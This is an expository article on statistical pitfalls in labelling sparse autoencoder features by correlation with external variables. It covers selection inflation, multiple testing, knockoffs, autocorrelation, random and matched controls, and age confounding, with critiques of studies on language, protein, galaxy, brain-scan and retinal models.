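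The same distinction appears in *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), in which Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a model of students' encrypted phone traffic. They label a feature "high communication", for instance, if messaging's average share of traffic in the feature's top 100 time windows is more than 1.5 times the normal level, and "low" if it is less than 0.7 times. When they tried 35 pairs of cutoffs on 60 labels, at least 83% of the labels stayed the same each time, and none switched between high and low. They also call an association between a feature and a student's stress, loneliness or poor sleep "robust" if it passes two further cutoffs. The number of robust associations was much less stable, ranging from 18 with the loosest pair of cutoffs to 3 with the strictest. Their main result, 14, comes from a pair between those two.

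### Why selected correlations are too high

Measured correlations include sampling error, and this error is on average more positive for features that pass a cutoff than for those that fail. Suppose many features each have a true correlation of 0.25 with some property, the standard error is 0.1, and the cutoff is 0.3. About 31% of them will pass, with an average measured correlation of 0.36. In a new sample, the average for those same features would be about 0.25.

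The best-known study of this effect is *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). It found that many brain imaging papers reported correlations above 0.8 between personality measures and brain activity, which is higher than the reliability of those measurements should allow. If the reliability is 0.8 for the personality scale and 0.7 for the scan, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.74.

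Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had arrived at their numbers, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated a personality measure with thousands of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue), picked the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels per experiment, and it reliably produced very high correlations and convincing scatter plots. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska.

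Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 10 people, a correlation has to be above 0.7 to reach p < 0.01, so every result that passes will be large whatever the true correlation is. This matters for sparse features because sample sizes vary widely. With tens of thousands of independent inputs, the standard error is below 0.01 and selection inflates correlations very little. It can inflate them a lot with 25 students, as in Mahmood and colleagues' study, or with a handful of market crashes.

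Vul and colleagues recommend choosing the voxels on one half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other. *InterPLM* did much the same when it found its protein features on one set of proteins and checked them on another. A stricter significance test on the original data may show that the correlation isn't zero, but the estimate of its size is still too high.

### How large a correlation can chance produce?

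Selection also creates labels where there is no relationship. Ten properties and 49,152 features make 491,520 correlations. If none of them were real, about 24,600 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. It arises even for a single feature when the best of ten properties is picked. If the tests are independent, a feature unrelated to any of the properties has a 40% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

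One solution is to work out how high the best chance correlation is likely to be and set the cutoff above it. Wu and Walmsley do this for galaxies photographed by the Euclid space telescope. They compare each feature with c = 46 Galaxy Zoo categories, using Spearman correlation, and keep the largest value regardless of sign. With n galaxies, the expected largest value for a meaningless feature is about

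√(2 log(2c) / (n − 1))

Chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). The largest of M independent draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log M) standard deviations above the mean. Here M is 2c because large negative correlations count as well as large positive ones.

For 46 categories, 2 log(92) is 9.04. Wu and Walmsley had 2,378 test galaxies for a model trained on volunteers' answers and 76,061 for one trained only on images. The formula gives √(9.04 / 2,377) ≈ 0.062 for the smaller set and √(9.04 / 76,060) ≈ 0.011 for the larger. The paper reports 0.041 and 0.0072, which result from using base-10 logarithms instead of the natural logarithms the formula requires. The formula also slightly overestimates the average when M is as small as 92, and the exact averages would be nearer 0.051 and 0.009.

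The slip does not affect the main result, because the 64 most frequently active features had average best correlations of 0.30 and 0.52. It matters more for the least important features of the model trained on volunteers' answers, whose average best correlation is only about 0.1.

The bar also rises with the number of features. The best of 1,000 meaningless features, each compared with 46 categories, would reach about 0.10 on the smaller set of galaxies. The next table applies the formula to a layer like those in Mishra's study, with ten properties and 8,192 features.

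| Independent series | Largest chance correlation, one feature | Largest chance correlation, 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A cutoff of 0.3 would let through many false labels with 100 series and almost none with 1,000. Without knowing the cutoff and the number of series, nobody can tell whether Mishra's labels include many false ones or almost none.

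The formula assumes independent observations, but successive days of a market index are not independent. It also assumes that chance correlations follow a bell curve, which fails for features that rarely fire. Suppose there are 1,000 series, a hundred for each of ten properties, and a feature fires on three of the series at random. There is about a 1% chance that all three have the same property, and if they do, the feature's correlation with that property is 0.16. In a layer of 8,192 such features, this would happen about 80 times, whereas the table gives 0.16 as about the highest value to expect in the whole layer. Requiring a feature to fire on some minimum number of inputs removes most of these cases.

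### Limiting the share of false labels

A cutoff strict enough to reject almost all chance correlations will also reject many real ones. The Bonferroni correction, a standard rule of this kind, divides the significance level by the number of tests. It gave a threshold of 0.00000888 in *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026), a search for signs of schizophrenia in brain recordings.

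The alternative is to accept some false labels but limit their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of reported findings that are false. If it is limited to 10%, a list of 200 labelled features should contain about 20 false labels or fewer on average.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank d a limit of (d/m) × q, where q is the desired false discovery rate. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that test and all those ranked before it. Suppose ten tests have p-values of 0.002, 0.006, 0.033, 0.038, 0.07, 0.09 and four above 0.3. With q = 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. The third p-value is over its limit, but the fourth is under, so the procedure accepts the first four tests. A threshold of 0.1 for every test would accept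 six, and the Bonferroni correction would accept two.

Mahmood and colleagues used this procedure on 70 features and three outcomes, with q = 0.05, and found 18 significant pairs. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies it to 16,384 features to find those that fire more often in proteins with some property than in proteins without it. That study sets a very low rate, 0.001, but also requires that a feature fire in at least 5% of the proteins with the property and that the difference in odds between the two groups be large.

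The extra filters are necessary because a p-value is a poor measure of how strong an association is. With 76,061 galaxies, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value below one in ten million. It would pass any of these corrections, but it is too weak to be the basis for a feature's name.

### Decoy features

Features in the same autoencoder often correlate with one another. If one of them follows a property, others that overlap with it will appear to follow it too, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure will correctly accept them all as associated with it. The knockoff method tests which features are informative about the property once the others are known. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest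 average activation from an autoencoder with 32,768.

1. Generate a decoy, called a knockoff, for each feature. The decoys have the same correlations with one another as the real features have, and each decoy relates to the other real features just as its original does. Their construction doesn't use the positive and negative labels, so they can have no connection with sentiment beyond what they share with the real features.
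2. Fit one model that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and decoy. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the decoy's weight from the size of the real feature's weight. Call the difference W.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select every feature with W ≥ t.

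If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the model can't distinguish it from its decoy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive values are due to luck. If 50 features have W ≥ t and 4 have W ≤ −t, the estimated false share is (1 + 4) / 50, or 10%. Because of the added 1, a test with q = 0.1 selects either no features or at least ten.

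Enkhbayar set q to 0.1, got a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 of the 512 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 25% is reasonable if the method's assumptions hold, but the 75% doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false selections and not the number of real features it misses. It could easily miss one of two features that carry the same information, since neither adds much to the other.

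Enkhbayar also calls the features with the most negative W misleading. But the method relies on useless features having a negative W about half the time, so a few values like −0.4 are not evidence of anything unusual.

The guarantee's main assumption is that swapping a feature with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the covariances of the real features, but sparse features aren't distributed that way. The feature with the third-highest W was active on 5.2% of inputs, so its column is almost all zeros with occasional positive values, while its decoy takes a different value on every sentence, often a negative one. Because the two aren't interchangeable, W may no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative for useless features. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian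 assumption in the abstract but later writes that the guarantee holds whatever the distribution. A simple check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels, rerun the whole procedure and count the features it selects.

The evidence also comes from only one layer of a small model, one task and one random seed, and a different set of random decoys could select different features. Enkhbayar measured the reported 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit the model.

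Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors in this way doesn't test what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it doesn't supply a label either. A feature that fires on the word "Oscar" could help predict that a review is positive and so be among the 129, but "positive sentiment" would be the wrong label for it.

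## Chance levels: slow-moving series, untrained models and matched controls

Wu and Walmsley's formula for the largest chance correlation works better for measurements of separate galaxies than for measurements on successive days. If a volatility index is high today, it will almost certainly be high tomorrow, so tomorrow's value adds very little information. Sea ice, financial stress and the features that track them also change slowly, and two slowly changing series can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

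### Why drifting series correlate by accident

Suppose two unrelated series cover the same 20 years of daily data, and each has one long high spell and one long low spell. Their correlation will be strongly positive if the high spells happen to overlap, and strongly negative if they fall in opposite decades. Although the data cover thousands of days, they provide only one or two independent comparisons between the series.

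Two unrelated series that drift slowly can appear significantly correlated, because a standard significance test assumes that every time point is independent. Kenneth Harris described this problem for brain recordings in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020). Guido Meijer demonstrated it with firing rates and prices, which both drift, in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (2021).

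To allow for this, statisticians replace the number of observations, n, with an effective sample size:

effective n = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between the feature's activation on one day and the next, and b is the same for the indicator. The formula assumes that this memory fades geometrically, so that values two days apart have a correlation of a², three days apart a³, and so on. The correlation between the feature and the indicator is essentially an average of n daily products. If the two series are unrelated, products k days apart have a correlation of (ab)ᵏ, and the variance of the average is

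(1/n) × [1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …)] = (1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

That is the variance that the effective number of independent days would give.

A record of 5,534 trading days covers about 22 years. If a and b are both 0.99, its effective sample size is 5,534 × 0.0199 / 1.9801, or about 56. If both are 0.998, it is about 11. The next table shows how this affects the absolute size of chance correlations. The last column is the median absolute size of the largest correlation among 500 unrelated feature-indicator pairs.

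| a and b | Effective sample size | Level that one unrelated pair exceeds 5% of the time | Typical largest of 500 unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,534 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 56 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.998 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a search of 500 pairs usually turns up a correlation above 0.7 by chance alone, so finding a feature that correlates at 0.7 with market stress would be unremarkable. These figures treat the 500 pairs as independent. Real features overlap with one another, and so do indicators, which lowers the chance maximum somewhat. The formula is also only rough when the effective sample is this small, and it is very sensitive to its inputs. Series with autocorrelations of 0.99 and 0.998 are hard to tell apart on a chart, but their effective samples differ fivefold. At exactly 1, where a series wanders without returning to an average, the effective sample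 is zero and a longer record doesn't help.

Only the product of a and b matters, so a feature that varies independently from day to day keeps the full 5,534 observations however slow the indicator is. One remedy is therefore to correlate daily changes instead of levels. If a series has a day-to-day correlation of 0.99 that decays geometrically over longer gaps, its daily changes have a correlation of only −0.005, so nearly every day counts as a separate observation again. But this tests whether the feature and the indicator change together from day to day. A feature that follows the general level of market stress, with some noise of its own each day, could fail even though its label is right.

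### Sliding one series past the other

A circular shift estimates the chance level from the data, without a formula for how memory fades. The researcher moves the indicator forward by some number of days, wraps the days that run past the end around to the beginning, and recomputes the correlation. Each series keeps its own slow swings, but they no longer line up. After many shifts, the researcher checks how often a shifted correlation is at least as large as the original. Shuffling individual days instead would destroy the slow swings and give the tiny chance levels in the first row of the table, which are too low.

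The method extends easily to a search over many pairs. Each shift moves all the indicators by the same amount, which preserves the overlaps among features and among indicators. The test recomputes all 500 correlations after each shift and compares the original maximum with the maxima from the shifted data.

Circular shifts fail when a series has a trend. A feature and an indicator may both rise in a straight line for unrelated reasons, such as a growing economy and a gradual change in how exchanges report data. Their correlation is then 1. Shifting the indicator by a fraction s of the record makes it rise, drop suddenly and rise again, which lowers its correlation with the feature to 1 − 6s(1 − s). That is −0.5 for a shift of half the record and below 1 for every s between 0 and 1. The unshifted correlation is therefore the highest, and the test rates the match as highly significant, although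 any two rising straight lines would give the same result. Cutting off the ends instead of wrapping them fixes this example, because the remaining stretches are still straight lines and every shift also gives a correlation of 1.

Shift tests can also overstate significance when the record is short. A series with a day-to-day correlation of 0.998 takes about 500 days to lose most of its correlation with its earlier values. If small shifts are excluded because they leave a real association almost intact, the thousands that remain amount to only about ten separate comparisons. An unrelated feature would then show a stronger correlation than all the shifted versions roughly one time in ten, even if the software reports a p-value of 0.001.

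A feature that only follows the time of year can pass a time-shift test against sea ice, because the two will correlate much better unshifted than shifted by six months. Shifting by whole years keeps the seasons aligned and tests whether the feature also follows how the ice differs from year to year.

### Features of an untrained network

A correlation can also be real without depending on anything the model has learned. A volatile price series and a calm one are different inputs, so they will produce different activity in almost any network, including one with random weights. An autoencoder trained on that activity might well have a "volatility" feature. To control for this, researchers can randomize the network's weights, run the same inputs through it, train a new autoencoder on the resulting activity and repeat the labelling.

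*InterPLM* applies this control to the protein model ESM-2-8M by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors. None of the shuffled model's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds strongly matched single amino acids, because amino acids are the model's input and even a shuffled network produces a different pattern of activity for each one. In the trained model, one glycine feature has an F1 of 0.995. The glycine label is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned any biology. A feature for a zinc finger is better evidence, since recognising one requires combining many amino acids.

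Language models give a less reassuring result when the score is the quality of a written description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
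- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

A fourth version kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so even the word's identity was lost. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on all of these versions and sampled 100 features from each. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

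In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent tokens fell to near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer.

The features themselves were different, however. The top examples for one feature of a random network all contained "Stark", in names such as Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model described this feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A feature in the trained network was active on "Development" and "Development Authority" in passages about economic development, and its description mentioned economic concepts and growth.

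To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is token t's share of the total activation in the feature's top examples. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and about 2.1 for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random models it was usually lower and didn't rise, which suggests that most of their features respond to one word or a few.

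Random weights can preserve this much because multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, the output is a sum of those same directions, each transformed by the matrix, and an autoencoder can then recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

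The untrained-model control is most important for indicators that are simple properties of the input, such as volatility, single amino acids or individual words. If a random network has a feature that tracks the property equally well, the association is still real, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to represent the property.

### Random directions in a trained network

The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomizes the autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two controls test different sources of apparent interpretability. Using an untrained network shows what comes from the input and the architecture, while using a random autoencoder shows how well arbitrary directions do in activity that training has already organized.

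Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three partly random autoencoders, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The first froze its feature directions at random values and learned only when to activate them. The second froze its random encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature, and learned the directions and activation thresholds. The third could adjust its directions but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

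The next table gives results for layer 12, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. For the probe, Korznikov and colleagues pick the single feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then predict the concept from that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

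| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe resembles labelling by correlation, since both search a large set of features for the best match to a known concept. Random directions achieve most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the set, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Information in the network's activity probably also contributes. If that activity separates positive reviews from negative ones, many random directions will separate them a little, and the search selects the best of these.

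Written descriptions also scored about the same for the autoencoder with nearly random directions (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). With the random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probes and editing, even with only three training runs each.

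The "nearly random" baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore have moved these features a long way towards something meaningful. The two baselines with fully fixed parts are better controls, and they do worse at editing.

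Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, build a random baseline into the labelling rule. RumiFold is a language model that they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. It stores information about each amino acid, which it then consults when writing an answer. Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on this stored information and compared the features with 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts in 100,000 proteins. To earn a label, a feature has to beat an untrained dictionary with equally many features at predicting the concept in proteins kept aside for the test. (A dictionary is the autoencoder's set of features.)

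By this rule, 13.7% of the active features in the final model got labels, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. If arbitrary directions qualify about as often as features in the untrained dictionary, about one in twelve of the final model's labels could be due to chance. The rest include some very specific features, such as one for histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96. Setting the threshold by this rule is better than using a round number like 0.5, because the threshold then adjusts to the data and to the number of features searched.

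The control randomizes the dictionary but leaves the model trained, so it doesn't show that RumiFold learned the concepts. RumiFold also receives its proteins from another trained network, ESM-C, and an autoencoder on that input had labels for 21.3% of its features, mostly for protein families. The comparison with the input is more informative for specific sites. Of 69 active-site concepts, 7 had their own feature in the ESM-C input, 13 in RumiFold before its fine-tuning on Gene Ontology terms, and 19 afterwards. Lu and colleagues note that these findings are only descriptive, since they haven't removed or added any features to see what changes.

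### Controls that fire as often

A feature's firing rate affects almost every score, most clearly enrichment. If a feature fires on a share f of all inputs, its enrichment for any concept can't exceed 1/f. A feature that fires on half the inputs can reach 2 at most, while one that fires on 0.1% can reach 1,000. A rare feature therefore has an advantage over a random direction that is active much of the time, regardless of what the feature means. A fair control should fire about as often and as strongly as the feature being tested.

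*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines tests that accept empty claims. Its simplest example comes from physics, where a common test of a simplified model is whether its variables predict their own future. A model that replaces every state of a system with zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite describing nothing about them. The obvious response is to try a test on empty candidates first and keep it only if it rejects them. The study uses an experiment with sparse features to check whether that is enough.

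The experiment used autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each feature's label was the next token with the highest enrichment when the feature fired, so a feature might get the label "York" if "York" often came next. Enrichment above 4 counted as a match. The study used separate parts of the text to train the autoencoders, choose the labels and test the labels.

Rare tokens caused a problem in an early version of the study. Suppose a feature fires on F of the N positions in a text, including all m positions where a particular token comes next. The feature's enrichment for that token is (m/F) / (m/N) = N/F, which doesn't depend on m, so a token that occurs three times can score as well as one that occurs three hundred times. The twelve "most selective" features initially had labels that occurred only 3 to 29 times, so the study began requiring at least 60 occurrences.

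The enrichment test then faced four empty candidates in each of the four layers:

- a random direction;
- a real feature's direction with its numbers shuffled;
- the same direction with noise added;
- the feature that fired least often.

It rejected all 16. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features they were based on scored between 137 and 187. The study itself says this suite tests little. The firing-rate limit may explain why. The first three kinds counted as active wherever the network's activity pointed even slightly in their direction. If that happened at half the positions, their enrichment could never have reached 4.

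The harder test was to remove a feature and measure how much worse the model's predictions became. For each of the 150 most enriched features in each layer, the study subtracted the feature's contribution and compared the increase in prediction error where the labelled token came next with the increase everywhere else. The study counted a label as supported if the error rose at the labelled positions and the two increases differed by more than 1.96 standard errors.

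Every feature also had three controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different labels. The study removed these too and measured the effect on the original feature's token. This tests whether removing any equally active feature would damage those predictions.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Labels with support | Matched controls with support |
|---|---|---|---|
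| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

The difference of 45 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58. Enrichment therefore gives some information about what a feature does, beyond how active it is. But more than half the labels had no support from the removal test, even though they had all passed a test that rejected all 16 empty candidates.

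The table leaves out 195 of the 600 features, nearly all because their token was too rare in the final part of the text. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test articles. Counting the features with rare tokens as failures would lower the overall figure to 31%.

A label without support isn't necessarily wrong, because the removal test can miss real effects. To check the test's sensitivity, the study removed directions calculated to have a strong influence on the labelled token. The test detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M but only 7% in layer 8 of Pythia-410M, so a failure in that layer is weak evidence against a label. When only Pythia-160M is counted, the test supported 40% of labels and none of the controls. The 90% figure is a rough guide, since the calculated directions should have larger effects than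 ordinary features. When the study instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% of the labels had support, though that test had no matched controls. For 30% of the features, neither test supported the label.

The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, but made seven changes after seeing the result. That run used one control per feature and gave 46% against 7%. The main conclusion was the same before and after the changes, so it probably doesn't depend on them.

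Even a feature that passes the removal test can fit two labels. A feature that fires on the word "New" would often fire just before "York", and removing it would harm predictions of "York" more than other predictions. It would also beat controls that fire equally often on unrelated words. The labels "the word New" and "York comes next" would both fit these results, and only cases where one label applies and the other doesn't could separate them.

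## Confounding between correlated indicators

External indicators can be hard to tell apart when they correlate with each other. Volatility rises with financial stress, and Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age, so a feature that tracks one indicator in either pair will usually correlate with the other. Larger samples and better controls for chance don't help, because the second correlation is real, even though it doesn't show that the feature represents the second indicator. Statisticians call a variable that produces such a correlation a confounder.

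### Subtracting what age explains

Suppose a feature of a brain-scan model correlates with age at 0.60, and a diagnosis of Alzheimer's correlates with age at 0.70 in the same people. If the feature is related to the diagnosis only through age, the two will still correlate at about 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Someone who compares the feature with the diagnosis alone, using a labelling threshold of 0.4, will label it an Alzheimer's feature.

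The partial correlation removes the part that age accounts for. Write f for the feature, d for the diagnosis and a for age:

r(f,d | a) = [r(f,d) − r(f,a) × r(d,a)] / √[(1 − r(f,a)²) × (1 − r(d,a)²)]

This is the same as predicting the feature from age with a straight line, predicting the diagnosis from age with another, and correlating the two sets of errors. If the measured correlation between feature and diagnosis is 0.45, the partial correlation is

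(0.45 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.03 / 0.571 ≈ 0.05

Almost all of the original 0.45 came from age. Controlling for age can even reverse the sign. If the measured correlation were 0.30, the partial correlation would be −0.21, so the feature would be higher in patients overall but lower in patients than in healthy people of the same age.

### Alzheimer's features in a brain-scan model

In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) built this adjustment into their labelling rule. They studied BrainIAC, a model trained on more than 85,000 brain MRI scans. Their main data were 13,218 scans of 1,974 people from an American study, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). About 35% of them had normal cognition, 53% mild cognitive impairment and 12% Alzheimer's. A second cohort, from an Australian study called AIBL, had 1,266 scans of 690 people.

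An ordinary autoencoder on the model's ninth layer had 1,536 features, of which only 23 ever fired. Nerrise and colleagues added a training penalty that gives similar feature scores to scans that the model represents similarly, and this raised the number to 161. They then labelled each feature in four steps:

1. Compute its partial Spearman correlation, controlling for age, with the diagnosis, sex, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's (APOE4), and five other conditions such as hypertension and depression.
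2. Apply a false discovery rate correction at 5% to all pairs of features and variables together.
3. Assign the feature to the category of the variable with the largest significant partial correlation, regardless of sign.
4. If no partial correlation is significant, call the feature "aging" if it correlates significantly with age, and "non-specific" otherwise.

This left 122 features non-specific. Seven were labeled "AD-related" and 13 were labeled with a comorbidity. The 16 features that fired most often all got clinical labels: five for Alzheimer's, six for sex and five for the gene variant.

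Nerrise and colleagues tested the labels by predicting which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's (343 did). The next table compares the team's features with several alternatives, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the model's activity varies most.

| Information used for the prediction | Number of inputs | AUROC |
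|---|---|---|
| 16 most frequently active features | 16 | 0.746 |
| Features of the ordinary autoencoder | 16 | 0.737 |
| PCA | 16 | 0.734 |
| "AD-related" features only | 7 | 0.720 |
| The model's full activity | 768 | 0.687 |
| Age, sex and gene variant, without a scan | 3 | 0.643 |
| Randomly chosen active features | 16 | 0.574 |
| Comorbidity features only | 13 | 0.507 |

The lead over PCA is small, and PCA has no labels, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are right. The difference between 0.720 and 0.507 is more relevant, and Nerrise and colleagues take it to confirm that the features separate Alzheimer's from other conditions. But firing rates could explain much of this difference. At least five of the seven "AD-related" features are among the 16 most active, and none of the comorbidity features are. Randomly chosen features, most of which also fire less often,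 do only a little better than the comorbidity features. A fairer comparison would use comorbidity and Alzheimer's features that fire equally often.

The adjustment also applies only to the label, so an "AD-related" feature can still carry plenty of information about age, which itself helps to predict Alzheimer's. A more direct test would add the seven features to age, sex and the gene variant and measure how much the prediction improves. The test also used each person's latest available scan. If some of these scans date from after the diagnosis changed, the task was partly to recognise Alzheimer's rather than predict it.

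The labels replicated well in the second cohort. Nerrise and colleagues applied the autoencoder to the AIBL scans without retraining it and recomputed the correlations. The features' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis agreed closely between the cohorts (r = 0.89), and six features were "AD-related" instead of seven. They also report 0.97 for the top 16 features, but this figure compares how strongly the features fire in each cohort, which could be stable even if every label were wrong. They couldn't repeat the prediction test because only 11 people in AIBL progressed from mild impairment to Alzheimer's.

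Replication makes chance an unlikely explanation for a correlation, but a correlation caused by a confounder present in both cohorts will also replicate. The labelling rule does not adjust for two possible confounders that appear in the results. Use of memantine, an Alzheimer's drug, was associated with 26 of the 161 features, and scanner make was associated with 11 to 29 features in each layer.

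### How the list of candidates decides the label

*GeoSAE* gives two accounts of what would happen without the age adjustment. According to the methods section, nearly every feature would appear related to Alzheimer's, because both the features and the diagnosis vary with age. According to the results section, no feature would be labeled as related to Alzheimer's, because every feature correlates more strongly with age than with the diagnosis.

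Both can be true if age is a candidate label in one case and not in the other. Suppose the feature from the worked example, which has correlations of 0.60 with age and 0.45 with diagnosis, also has a correlation of 0.10 with sex. It is labeled "AD-related" if the only candidates are diagnosis and sex, but "aging" if age is also a candidate. When every feature has this pattern, adding age as a candidate changes nearly all of the "AD-related" labels to "aging", although the features themselves are the same.

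The rule that Nerrise and colleagues used adjusts for age and leaves it off the list, so a feature that mostly follows age, like the example, can get another label. After adjustment, the example feature's correlation with diagnosis is 0.05. If sex is unrelated to age, the feature's correlation with sex becomes 0.10 / 0.8, or about 0.13, and the rule would call it a sex feature. Without the link to sex, the rule would call it "AD-related" as long as 0.05 was significant. It easily would be if all 13,218 scans were independent, but many are repeat scans of the same brain. With one scan per person, the correlation might not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

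"AD-related" therefore means that diagnosis had the strongest association left after the adjustment, not that the feature mainly tracks the disease. Reporting each feature's correlation with age beside its label would make this clear.

### Glaucoma features that also follow age

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found similar mixing in models of retinal photographs. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and becomes more common with age. Both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sharma trained autoencoders on three models, using ODIR-5K, a collection of 6,713 photographs. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with 48 active on each image patch.

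For each model, Sharma listed the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma and the 20 that best predicted an age of 60 or over. The two lists shared seven features for RETFound and six for Dual-IFM, which were both trained on retinal images, and two for DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, Sharma randomly reassigned age and sex among the patients 1,000 times, which gave an average of 0.3 shared features or fewer.

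That chance level is too low for deciding whether a feature follows both variables. Glaucoma patients in ODIR-5K are about five years older than the other patients, so a feature that responds only to glaucoma will also predict age a little. The shuffle also breaks this link between age and disease. Sharma acknowledges this and concludes that single features mix the two kinds of information, but does not conclude that the model's predictions depend on the mixture. A stricter shuffle would reassign ages only among patients with the same diagnosis, which would preserve the link.

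Sharma applied the autoencoder to PAPILA, a second dataset with 420 photographs. Nine of RETFound's ten strongest glaucoma features still predicted glaucoma in the same direction. If each direction were a coin toss, nine or more would agree only about 1% of the time. But glaucoma patients are older than healthy people in both datasets, and the gap is especially large in PAPILA, so a feature that correlates with age would tend to keep its direction too. The strongest age feature on ODIR-5K became one of the strongest glaucoma features on PAPILA, and two of PAPILA's five strongest glaucoma features were also among its five strongest age features.

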